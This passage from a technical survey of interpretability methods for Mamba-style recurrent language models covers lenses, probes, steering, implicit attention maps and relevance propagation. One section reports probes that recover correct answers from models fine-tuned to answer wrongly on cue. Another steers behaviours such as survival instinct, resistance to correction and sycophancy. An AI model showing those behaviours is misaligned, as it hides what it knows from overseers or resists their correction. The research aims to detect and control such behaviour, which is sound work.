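| Multilingual mapping | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
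| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state lens scored higher than all three stream lenses on every task. When Wang and Reid shuffled the state's entries before applying the lens, its score fell to 0.164 or lower on every task, although the drop was small on poetry. In the original Mamba and two versions of its 2026 successor, Mamba-3, the state lens scored higher than the Jacobian lens applied to the stream on four or five of the six tasks. That count uses the better of two forms of the state lens for each task, which slightly favours the state.

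The tuned lens did better than the logit lens on only three of the six tasks. A lens has lower perplexity when it gives the text's next token a higher probability, but an intermediate concept such as Seattle is usually not the next token. Researchers looking for such concepts therefore can't choose a lens by its perplexity.

The Jacobian lens worked less well on Mamba-2's residual stream than its results on transformers would suggest. It beat both older lenses on all six tasks in Pythia but lost to the logit lens on three of them in Mamba-2. One entry of Mamba-2's residual stream is about 128 times the typical size, and it makes many of the lens's token directions nearly parallel. Removing this entry from the lens's output did not solve the problem, since scores fell on three tasks and rose clearly only on poetry.

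The two lenses also differ in how long a concept stays visible. In one middle layer of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. For a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, May appeared in the stream near the end but never reached the state lens's top 100. Mamba-2 answered both questions correctly, so a concept's absence from one lens is not enough to conclude that the model hasn't worked it out.

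Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words. Towards the end of a list, the state lens could find on average 7.5 of the earlier words in Mamba and 6.7 in Mamba-2, compared with 2.1 for a lens on Pythia's stream. Pythia keeps earlier tokens in its KV cache, which the lens does not read, and Wang and Reid did not ask the models to recall the lists, so these figures don't show that Mamba remembers more than a transformer. In a hybrid, reading both the stream and the state still leaves out the KV cache.

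### Probes on models trained to answer wrongly

Paulo and colleagues repeated an experiment that tests whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that outputs the wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mamba-2.8B for each of eleven tasks with two possible answers. Each copy learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. They did the same with BTLM, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same text.

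The linear probes were trained on the residual stream using only easy questions from Alice's prompts, then tested on hard questions from Bob's. In the test, the questions were harder and the model was no longer giving the right answers. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

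Six ways of training a probe averaged between 0.71 and 0.78 across the tasks on Mamba, and between 0.66 and 0.75 on the transformer BTLM. The paper's summary lists 0.52 for one of the BTLM probes, but that probe's scores on the individual tasks average 0.71. The simplest method, which uses the difference between the average activations for the two answers as the probe's direction, did best on both models.

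Scores varied widely between tasks. On sentiment, most Mamba probes scored 0.97 or 0.98. On hard addition questions in Bob's prompts, Mamba's own output scored 0.31, worse than guessing, while the difference-in-means probe scored 0.73, so the probe could recover correct answers that the model did not give. On modular addition and squaring, probes did no better than chance. The model's output scored only 0.59 on hard modular addition in Alice's prompts, so there may have been little for a probe to find. On squaring it scored 0.77, which suggests that the probes missed information present in the model.

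Two of the six methods, CCS and CRC, train without the correct answers and search for a direction that separates statements from their negations. When the team trained them on a mixture of all the prompts, CRC still averaged 0.69 on Mamba, but CCS fell to 0.54. BTLM showed the same pattern.

The team also tried to detect Bob's prompts without training on any of them. They combined the probe outputs from all layers into one vector per question, measured how these vectors vary across Alice's easy questions, and flagged questions that fell far outside that range. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba, slightly lower than the 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM.

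All of these probes read the residual stream, so the experiment did not test whether the recurrent state holds the answer in an equally simple form. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes steering as a causal test for probes. If adding the probe's direction to the activations consistently changes the behaviour, the direction probably influences it. Paulo and colleagues did not run this test on the Alice and Bob models, though they did study steering with other behaviours.

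### Steering the stream and the state

Steering vectors derive partly from work on recurrent models. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes an approach that researchers used on LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, before applying it to GPT-2. They searched for a vector that made the frozen model reproduce a given sentence, then did arithmetic with such vectors, for instance subtracting the average vector for negative reviews from the average for positive ones.

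Contrastive steering, the method that Paulo and colleagues tested, doesn't need this search. It starts with pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. In one example, someone proposes to change the model so that it uses more slang, and the answers are to consent or to refuse. One prompt of each pair ends with the answer that shows the behaviour of interest, and the other ends with the opposite. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations at the answer letter:

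$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[z^\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[z^\ell \mid \text{opposite}], \qquad z^\ell \leftarrow z^\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, usually between −3 and 3, and a negative value should make the behaviour less likely. State steering applies the same recipe to the recurrent state:

$$V_\ell = \mathbb{E}[S^\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[S^\ell \mid \text{opposite}], \qquad S^\ell \leftarrow S^\ell + \alpha\, V_\ell$$

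The team fine-tuned Mamba, RWKV-5 and BTLM on the same chat data, then tested steering on seven behaviours, including corrigibility (accepting correction), survival instinct, hallucination and sycophancy. Steering the residual stream worked best in the middle layers of every model, but the effects were modest. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba (survival instinct) and 0.2 for BTLM (hallucination). Steering hardly changed several behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in either model.

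These two maxima are a weak basis for ranking the architectures because they come from different behaviours. The team also picked the best layer for each multiplier, which inflates the maximum for a model with erratic results. At 7 billion parameters, steering affected RWKV-5 less than the transformer Llama-2-7b-chat on some behaviours, but more consistently. A larger multiplier on Llama-2 sometimes had less effect than a smaller one. Llama-2 had also gone through different chat training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

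Paulo and colleagues' results did not support their expectation that recurrent models would be easier to steer than transformers. They had expected this because all information about earlier text has to pass through a compressed state. State steering worked on both Mamba and RWKV-5, and adding stream steering usually increased the effect slightly, but the combined effect was always smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination did slightly worse than stream steering alone.

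The likely reason is that the two interventions overlap. A recurrent layer computes what it writes to its state from the residual stream, so a vector added to the stream also changes the state in that layer and the layers above it. The state may therefore already contain part of the change that adding $V_\ell$ would make. A second reason is that the outcome is a probability, and the same intervention changes a probability less as it nears 0 or 1. Paulo and colleagues suggest only the first explanation, and they did not measure how far stream steering had already moved the state along $V_\ell$.

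A practical advantage of state steering is that a change to the state carries over to later tokens without further intervention, whereas stream steering adds its vector at every token while the model generates. Paulo and colleagues built a state vector for RWKV-5 from one pair of prompts, "Use French" and "Write in English". They added half of it once, just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French. Vectors from other pairs changed the mood or style. One for text messages produced a chatty message at multiplier 1 and only "U ok?" at multiplier 2.

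These are selected examples, with no success rates. A long French story does not show that the edit stayed in the state throughout, because once the first sentence is in French, the text itself can keep the model writing in French even if the edit has decayed. But the idea that the state carries language fits experiments on hybrids, where researchers found both language and persona in the recurrent state.

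Wang and Reid tested state steering on more models and with random controls. Their prompts ask for a member of a category, such as a country, after a few answered examples. If the model would normally say Canada, they try to make it say Brazil. The lens gives a direction $a$ for the original word and $b$ for the target, both scaled to length 1, and the edit is

$$x \leftarrow x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

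where $x$ is either a residual vector or a state. The absolute value ensures that the edit always pushes towards the target. Earlier versions used $x \cdot a$ itself, which pushes the wrong way whenever it is negative. Wang and Reid applied the edit at every token of the prompt in the middle half of the layers, and counted a success when the target entered the model's five most likely next tokens.

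| Model | Stream only | State only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | 417 of 446 (93%) | 290 of 446 (65%) | 426 of 446 (96%) |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | 291 of 335 (87%) | 258 of 335 (77%) | 333 of 335 (99%) |
| Mamba-3, 1.5 billion | 713 of 728 (98%) | 662 of 728 (91%) | 677 of 728 (93%) |
| Nemotron-3.5, hybrid, 30 billion | 605 of 621 (97%) | 489 of 621 (79%) | 621 of 621 (100%) |

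Random directions of the same size succeeded at most 20 times in any of these settings, and the reversed edit to Mamba-2's state never succeeded. Changing the state alone is therefore enough to control the next word in most trials. The older version of the edit failed in all 335 Mamba-2 trials when applied to the state, so an early negative result on state steering may reflect the formula rather than the architecture. But the new edits can also be larger than the old ones, and Wang and Reid did not compare the two at equal strength.

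Getting the model to reason with the new concept was much harder. Suppose a question describes Einstein without naming him and asks for the physicist's first name. After an edit that replaces Einstein with Newton, the model should answer "Isaac", but it often outputs "Newton". On 90 questions of this kind, editing only Mamba-3's state produced the intended answer 16 times, compared with once without an edit. State edits succeeded only once in Mamba and twice in Mamba-2.

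Editing the stream as well removed all of Mamba-3's gains, leaving no successes in 90. With the older formula, editing the state alone gave 12 successes and editing both gave 14. The effect of combining stream and state steering therefore depends on the edit as well as the model, which is a reason to test each site separately before using both.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that a probe trained on a transformer also worked on Falcon-Mamba after a rotation of the activation space. They also found that steering directions worked when estimated from a layer's own output, but not when estimated from the summed residual stream. All of these methods shift a whole vector or state, unlike Young's edits to single writes.

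### Multiplying activations at a bottleneck

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use the word "steering" for a different operation. They multiply selected activations by a fixed number and look for higher benchmark scores, without a target behaviour. Their main model, Mamba-130M, has 24 layers and a residual stream 768 entries wide. They choose what to multiply in five steps:

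1. They split the model's weights into pieces of which only a few matter for any one input, using an existing method called stochastic parameter decomposition. For each layer, they compute the entropy of the pieces' importance, which is high when many pieces matter about equally. It peaks at 1.19 in layer 20, compared with 1.02 in the layer before and 0.92 in the layer after, and they take this peak as the sign of a bottleneck.
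2. In layer 20, they use an implicit attention matrix to weight each token by its influence, and add up the layer's activation vectors with these weights. The result has 768 entries, which they call activation subspaces.
3. They keep the 668 entries that vary most across texts from the Pile, and call them delta-sensitive because they attribute the variation to Mamba's step size $\Delta$.
4. They set each of these entries to zero in turn and measure next-token accuracy. Accuracy drops by more than 2 per cent for 435 entries and changes by at most 2 per cent for another 155.
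5. They try factors between 0.1 and 100, and settle on multiplying the 435 entries by 5 and the 155 by 2.

The method multiplies 590 of the 768 entries (77 per cent) in the layer's activation vector, which is more than the word "subspace" suggests. It does not act on the recurrent state, which holds 24,576 numbers per layer in this model.

Sunku Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 8.27 per cent across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, without tuning for individual tasks. The conference abstract of *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* gives the same figure for five models. In their slides, they describe it as a gain in next-token accuracy. That is an unusual measure for IFEval, one of the six benchmarks, which was designed to check whether a model's answers follow instructions. A model can get better at predicting the next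 token without getting better at following instructions.

Like the overall average, scores on long inputs improved, though by less in larger models. On RULER, a set of retrieval and question-answering tests that the team ran at 1,000 tokens, the average score rose from 72.6 to 78.3 per cent for Mamba-130M, from 84.2 to 86.2 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and from 85.1 to 86.8 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

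Other numbers in the paper make the claim harder to accept. The text reports a 17.5 per cent gain for Mamba on IFEval, but a table comparing steering targets shows accuracy at 72.5 per cent both before and after steering the chosen entries. Multiplying random entries or other layers lowered accuracy, so the table shows only that steering the chosen entries does less damage. During tuning, a factor of 5 raised accuracy from 47.0 to 48.5 per cent and a factor of 2 raised it to 47.4, while a factor of 1.5 lowered it to 43.0. This irregular pattern suggests that the 1.5-point gain could be noise.

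The evidence for the bottleneck itself is also ambiguous. Removing layer 20's activations raised accuracy from 63.5 to 77.0 per cent, and removing only the delta-sensitive entries raised it to 78.0. Making most of those entries five times as large also improved accuracy, which is surprising if the model does better without them. Sunku Mohan and colleagues argue that too much information passes through a fragile part of the layer, so either change can help. But because this explanation fits both removal and amplification, it predicts little about what a new intervention will do. Their slides also equate a bottleneck with low entropy, whereas the paper identifies it by high entropy. Entropy does peak at a similar depth, 83 to 90 per cent of the way through the network, in all five sizes of Mamba they examined.

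To test whether the bottleneck causes the weak scores, the team trained Stable-Mamba, a new architecture designed to avoid the bottleneck, from scratch. The entropy peak shrank by 22 per cent, and at 130 million parameters Stable-Mamba averaged 81.7 per cent on RULER, compared with 72.6 per cent for ordinary Mamba.

However, Stable-Mamba makes seven changes at once, and the team lacked the computing power to test them separately. It runs three recurrences with different decay rates in parallel, adds sparse attention and extra gates, and needs about 2.8 times as much computation per token. Adding a little attention is known to improve retrieval in recurrent models, so that change alone could explain the higher scores. The retrained model does better on these tests, but this doesn't show that the layer-20 bottleneck caused the original model's lower scores.

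Even if the gain in benchmark scores were solid, it would not be the same as steering a behaviour. In contrastive steering, the researcher chooses a behaviour and can test for it clearly. A positive multiplier should make the behaviour more likely, a negative one should make it less likely, and a random vector should do neither. Multiplying most of a layer by 5 has no target behaviour and no opposite. It is closer to retuning a badly adjusted component, and could raise scores without giving anyone control over what the model does.

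## Mamba's recurrence rewritten as an attention matrix

A probe or lens can show what the residual stream contains at one position, but not which earlier tokens that information came from. To find out, researchers who study transformers often start with an attention map, because the model has already computed a weight for every pair of tokens. Mamba does not compute these weights, but its recurrence is linear, so researchers can calculate them from the decays, writes and reads of an ordinary run. Ali and colleagues did this and built explanation methods on the result.

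### Unrolling the recurrence

Take one Mamba channel, and leave out the channel index and the bypass constant $D$. Starting from an empty state, the first three states are

$$h_1 = \bar B_1 x_1$$

$$h_2 = \bar A_2 \odot \bar B_1 x_1 + \bar B_2 x_2$$

$$h_3 = \bar A_3 \odot \bar A_2 \odot \bar B_1 x_1 + \bar A_3 \odot \bar B_2 x_2 + \bar B_3 x_3$$

Each new token multiplies all the older terms by its own decay and adds one term of its own. The layer then reads the state by taking its dot product with $C_t$, so every output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far:

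$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} \tilde a_{t,i}\, x_i, \qquad \tilde a_{t,i} = C_t \cdot \left(\bar A_t \odot \cdots \odot \bar A_{i+1} \odot \bar B_i\right)$$

The weight on token $i$ is the product of the read vector, the decays since token $i$, and the write vector. The current token's weight has no decays, and $D$ is added to it. The implicit attention matrix contains these weights, with one row per output and one column per input.

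Suppose a three-token example has a one-number state, decays of 0.5 and 0.8 at tokens 2 and 3, write weights of 1, 2 and 1, read weights of 1, and inputs of 1, 1 and −1. In the third row of the attention matrix, the weight is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4 for token 1, 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for token 2, and 1.0 for token 3.

| | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 | Sum of weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
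| Row 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Row 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Row 3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The third output is 0.4 + 1.6 − 1.0 = 1.0. The recurrence gives the same answer. The state goes from 1 to 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5, and then to 0.8 × 2.5 − 1 = 1.0.

Unlike the rows of a softmax attention matrix, these rows need not sum to one, and their weights can be negative. If the read weight at token 3 were −1, the third row would change sign. In softmax attention, one token can gain weight only if others lose it, whereas a Mamba channel can give large weights to many tokens at once.

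The product of decays, which has no counterpart in ordinary attention, makes the weight between two tokens depend on every token between them. Ali and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified channel that counts how many ones in a row end at the current token. The channel uses its input as the decay, so a zero resets the count. They prove that one attention head working on single numbers can't compute this count.

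### The first maps and how they performed

Ali and colleagues compared matrices from Mamba-130M with attention maps from the transformer Pythia-160M, using the first 64 tokens of each text. The two looked similar, and in both models links between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers. But before plotting the Mamba matrices, they took absolute values and rescaled them to a common range, which hides the signs and sizes that distinguish Mamba's values from softmax weights. They note that some columns that look active in the plots have very small values.

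Each channel has its own attention matrix, so mamba-370m, with 48 layers of 2,048 channels, produces 98,304 matrices for every prompt. That is far too many to inspect, even though the matrices within a layer differ only through $A$ and the step size $\Delta$.

Ali and colleagues therefore average the matrices over all channels in a layer for their explanation methods. In attention rollout, a method from transformer research, they add an identity matrix to represent the residual stream and multiply the results from all layers. A second method, Mamba-Attribution, first multiplies the averaged matrix by the gradient of a chosen class score and keeps only the positive entries. Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative, so averaging can cancel a positive weight in one channel against a negative weight in another even when both channels matter.

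The main tests used image classifiers, which treat patches of a picture as tokens. The team masked the pixels that a method ranked as most relevant, expecting accuracy to fall quickly, then repeated the test starting with the least relevant pixels, expecting accuracy to hold up. Mamba did better than a vision transformer on the first test with two of three methods, but worse on the second with all three. Ali and colleagues suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower its accuracy in both tests however good the maps were. On film reviews, Mamba-Attribution performed about as well as a similar method on the transformer BERT.

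### Adding the convolution, the gate and normalisation

These first maps cover only the recurrence and leave out Mamba's short convolution and output gate. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, put these parts into the same matrix. For each channel, they write

$$H = G\, \tilde A\, Z\, M$$

where the factors, from right to left, follow the order of the computation:

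1. $M$ is the convolution, a fixed matrix whose rows contain shifted copies of the filter.
2. $Z$ is the SiLU activation. Since SiLU multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, the team puts the sigmoid values from the current run on the diagonal of a matrix.
3. $\tilde A$ is the implicit attention matrix of the recurrence.
4. $G$ holds the output gate's values on its diagonal.

For Mamba-2, another diagonal matrix on the left represents the normalisation. The projections before and after these steps don't mix tokens, so Wolf and colleagues leave them out.

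The extra factors, which a map of the recurrence alone leaves out, can change the result considerably. If a convolution in the three-token example averages the current and previous inputs, and we ignore the activation, the third row changes from 0.4, 1.6 and 1.0 to 1.0, 1.3 and 0.5, because the recurrence's input at each position now comes partly from the previous token. An output gate of 0.1 at token 3 then shrinks the row to 0.10, 0.13 and 0.05.

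The same construction works for RWKV-4 and Griffin, which combines a gated recurrence with local attention. RWKV-4's core weights are positive and sum to one, as in softmax attention, before the gate rescales them. For simplicity, Wolf and colleagues ignore the token shift on RWKV's values, so their maps omit information that reaches a position through that shift.

Their image tests compare the old and new matrices on the same model, which avoids the problem of one architecture being more sensitive to masking. The scores below are areas under the accuracy curve, in per cent:

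| Pixels masked first | Method | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, whole block | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant (lower is better) | Averaged maps | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| | Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| | Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Least relevant (higher is better) | Averaged maps | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| | Rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| | Attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

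The whole-block matrix does better on both tests with every method, so greater sensitivity to masking can't explain the improvement. The gains on language were smaller. One test on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, starts from an empty prompt and restores the most relevant tokens first. With the whole-block matrix, the score rose from 0.915 to 0.934 for a Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters and from 0.918 to 0.939 for one with 2.8 billion. In another test, which removes the least relevant tokens first, the resulting error in the model's output fell by 10 to 13 per cent. The results table's caption reverses which direction is better, but these are improvements according to both the test definitions and the accompanying text.

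Wolf and colleagues removed the factors one at a time and measured how well the maps outlined the object in a picture. With all factors, the overlap with the true outline was 62.5 per cent. Removing the activation barely changed it (62.4), but removing the gate lowered it to 55.8, and removing the convolution lowered it to 50.6. The recurrence alone scored 53.2, so adding the gate and activation without the convolution made the maps slightly worse.

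They also used the maps to choose which words to point out to a model in few-shot prompts. Averaged over three tasks and two model sizes, accuracy rose by 4.9 points with the older matrix and by another 1.2 with the new one, so most of the benefit did not depend on the new matrix's more complete formula.

The whole-block view has also influenced the design of new models. Schneider, Zimerman and Nachmani (2025) suspected that Mamba gives too much weight to irrelevant tokens because it lacks a softmax. In *Differential Mamba*, they tried to remove the excess by subtracting one implicit attention matrix from another. Subtracting only the recurrences gave worse results than ordinary Mamba. Subtracting whole blocks, with added normalisation, lowered the perplexity of a 12-layer model on Wikipedia text from 20.4 to 20.0.

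### One contribution for each pair of tokens

Averaging thousands of channel maps ignores how the layer combines the channels. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, instead follow each token's share of the computation through to the layer's output. They split what a layer writes at position $t$ into one vector for each earlier token:

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} T_t(x_i)$$

Here $y_t$ and $T_t(x_i)$ are vectors as wide as the residual stream. $T_t(x_i)$ is token $i$'s contribution in every channel, multiplied by the output gate and passed through the layer's final projection, which adds the channels together with their signs preserved. Each layer then has one map, and each entry is a single number calculated from a vector.

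Pitorro and Treviso offer three ways to calculate that number. The simplest, the $\ell_2$ version, uses the vector's length. ALTI, a method developed for transformers, measures how much closer the contribution brings the sum to the layer's actual output, and gives zero to tokens whose contributions move the sum further away. ALTI-Logit measures how much a contribution raises the score of the predicted token, and adds this up across layers.

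The SiLU activation is an obstacle because it comes after the convolution has mixed several tokens, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso apply it to each token's share separately. If two tokens contribute 2 and −1 to a channel, the model computes SiLU(1) = 0.73, but applying SiLU to each contribution gives 1.76 and −0.27, which add up to 1.49. The error they measured grows with depth, from 0.21 in the first third of a 48-layer Mamba-2 model to 0.57 in the last third.

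Training a version without the activation removes the error, and that version translated German almost as well as the original (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard quality score). Wolf and colleagues' method avoids retraining by keeping the sigmoid fixed at its observed value. It splits the same 0.73 into 1.46 and −0.73, which add up exactly. The two methods divide the credit differently, and neither division is the only correct one.

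To test the maps, Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, a task in which each copied token should depend on its original. On Mamba-2, the $\ell_2$ map found these pairs with an average precision of 0.86, compared with 0.49 for the averaged maps of Ali and colleagues. On Mamba, the best LaTIM version scored 0.47 and the averaged maps 0.36. This expected pattern is inferred from the task, though, and no intervention confirmed that the models copied this way.

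For translation, Pitorro and Treviso compared the maps with word alignments made by people. For a 130-million-parameter Mamba, the error rate was 0.46 for the $\ell_2$ version and 0.84 for the averaged maps. Each figure comes from that method's best layer, which a researcher couldn't identify without reference alignments. When they combined all layers, the ALTI-Logit version had an error rate of 0.68, worse than the 0.50 for relevance propagation. A map that matches human alignments looks sensible to people, but it may not show what the model used.

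### Weights and effects

An implicit attention matrix reproduces the layer's output exactly for the prompt it was calculated from, but it can't be used to predict the output for a different prompt, because Mamba computes the decay, write and read terms from the input.

In the three-token example, token 2 contributes 1.6 to the third output, and subtracting that contribution leaves −0.6. If we instead replace token 2 with a filler token whose input is 0 and whose decay is 1, the state stays at 1 after the filler, and the third output is 0.8 × 1 − 1 = −0.2. Replacing the token therefore lowers the output by 1.2, not 1.6. The difference arises because the original token 2 both wrote new content and halved what remained of token 1. In the matrix, only the new content counts as token 2's contribution, while the halving appears as a smaller weight for token 1.

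The difference can be larger in a real layer, because the convolution carries a changed token into the gates and writes of the next three positions. Researchers set entries of the matrix to zero to block information between two tokens. This leaves all the other weights unchanged, so it measures something different from removing the word from the text.

In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead run the model with and without the chosen tokens, measure the change in the log-probability of the model's response, which they keep fixed, and divide that change among the tokens. When a weight and a value both change, they split the joint effect equally between the two, and in Gated DeltaNet they apply a similar rule to keys, queries and gates. The scores add up to the measured change, and a negative score means the token made the response less likely. On Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace beat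 an earlier attribution method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks by one deletion measure and on 12 by another. Liang and colleagues did not compare it with implicit attention maps, so the size of any advantage over them is unknown.

A large weight can also have little effect. The input it multiplies may be close to zero, the output gate may be nearly closed, or the final projection may cancel one channel against another. LaTIM accounts for all of these within a layer, but not for what happens in later layers, which may not use the result or may get the same information from elsewhere.

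Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, give an example from the softmax attention of a hybrid model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model had to look up one entry in an eight-entry dictionary, and one attention layer put 0.83 of its weight on the right entry. Switching off token mixing in the three preceding recurrent layers cut that weight to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers recovered the entry. The only visible loss was that the answer's lead over an alternative fell by half. In the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, the same kind of intervention cut accuracy to 0.13. The attention map alone would not have shown which model depended on that layer.

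A large weight on a position also need not mean that the model is using the token there, because above the first layer the input at position $i$ already contains information from earlier positions. Rollout is meant to correct for this by multiplying matrices across layers, but it uses matrices averaged over channels.

### Gated DeltaNet

In Gated DeltaNet, the product of decays becomes a product of matrices, but a head still has one weight for each pair of tokens:

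$$\tilde a_{t,i} = \beta_i\, k_i^\top M_{i+1} M_{i+2} \cdots M_t\, q_t, \qquad M_j = \alpha_j\left(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^\top\right)$$

In Mamba-2, this weight splits into a match between key and query and a separate number for how much of the write has survived. Here the two are inseparable. Suppose that token 1 has the key (1, 0) and token 2 has the key (0.6, 0.8), with full write strength and no decay. The weights after token 2 depend on the query as follows:

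| Query | Token 1, without the correction | Token 1, with the correction | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the same as token 1's key | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8), the same as token 2's key | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1), at right angles to token 1's key | 0 | −0.48 | 0.8 |

Token 1 keeps 64 per cent of its weight for one query and none for another. For the last query, its weight is negative even though its key doesn't match the query at all. The negative weight comes entirely from writing token 2's value, which subtracted part of token 1's value.

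*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same output in a second way. It keeps the plain match between key and query as the weight, and replaces each value with the correction that the token wrote. In the example, token 2's value becomes $v_2 - 0.6\,v_1$. For the last query, token 1 has weight 0 and token 2 has weight 0.8, so the output is again $0.8\,v_2 - 0.48\,v_1$. As *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) points out, the stored values are no longer independent of each other. In a map of these weights, content that came from token 1 would appear to come from token 2. Anyone publishing a map of a Gated DeltaNet layer therefore has to state which values the weights multiply. The approximate map in TransformerLens uses the original values without the correction, so it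 would give the wrong output for all three queries in this example.

Other architectures share this problem. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), RWKV-7 and DeltaProduct also use variants of this update, and some versions allow a write strength above 1. With a strength of 1.5, a later token multiplies whatever lies along its key by −0.5, so an earlier token's weight can change sign as the text continues. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) notes that such updates can solve some state-tracking tasks that simple decays can't, which gives designers a reason to keep them.

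Yang, Wang and colleagues suggested that the full matrix might interest interpretability researchers, but they avoided it in training because their formula for it needs a matrix inverse, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the text's length. To explain a single prediction, a researcher needs only one row, which can be computed without the inverse. The researcher multiplies the query $q_t$ by $M_t$, then by $M_{t-1}$ and so on back through the text, and at each token takes the dot product with the key and multiplies by the write strength. The computation for a row grows only in proportion to the text's length.

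## Relevance propagation through gates and recurrences

An implicit attention matrix describes only one layer, so researchers have to combine the matrices across layers. Relevance propagation instead starts from a single output, such as the score of the predicted class, and distributes it backwards through the network to the input tokens.

### Gradients and conservation

A gradient measures how fast the output would change if one input changed slightly, which is different from how much that input contributed. Take the function $3x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 5$. The gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, yet $x_1$ contributes only 0.3 to the output and $x_2$ contributes 5. Multiplying each gradient by its input recovers these contributions. A token enters a language model as an embedding vector, so its score under this method, gradient × input, is the dot product of its embedding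 and the gradient. (Researchers also use gradients to score connections between layers.)

The scores of gradient × input add up to the output for a linear function like this one, but generally not for a nonlinear network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes them add up by imposing a conservation rule at every step. A unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes all of it to the units $j$ that feed it:

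$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}$$

In a linear layer, each input usually receives a share of the unit's relevance proportional to what it added to the unit's value. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares this rule to the conservation of electric charge in a circuit. However, a layer's constant bias terms also take a share, so some relevance is not assigned to any token.

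Gates break the sum. Suppose a layer multiplies a signal of 4, which came from an earlier token, by a gate of 0.5, which came from the current token. The output is 2. The gradient for the signal is 0.5 and the gradient for the gate is 4, so gradient × input gives each of them 2, and the total is twice the output. Two other rules conserve the sum but divide it differently:

| Rule | Earlier token (signal) | Current token (gate) | Sum |
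|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Treat the gate as a constant | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Give each factor half | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Researchers first met this problem in LSTMs, whose gates control what enters, stays in and leaves the memory. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) extended LRP to the product of a gate and a signal, and the usual solution became to assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Arras and colleagues argue that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. They also derive the rule by expanding the product around the nearest point where it equals zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the signal must be zero at that point and therefore receives all the relevance.

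### MambaLRP's three changes

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) applies gradient × input to Mamba and identifies three components where the sum of relevance scores is not conserved: the SiLU activation, the selective scan (Mamba's input-dependent recurrence) and the output gate.

SiLU multiplies a number $x$ by its own sigmoid, $\sigma(x)$. At $x = 1$ the output is 0.73, but gradient × input gives 0.93 because the gradient also includes the change in the sigmoid. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold the sigmoid at its value in the current run, as Wolf and colleagues do in their implicit attention matrix. SiLU then multiplies $x$ by a constant, so gradient × input equals the output and total relevance is conserved.

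In the selective scan, the current token determines the decay $\bar A_t$, the write vector $\bar B_t$ and the read vector $C_t$, so a gradient flows back through all three as well as through the state. The team treats all three as constants. The scan is then an ordinary linear recurrence, and each state entry divides its relevance between the old state and the new input in proportion to what each added:

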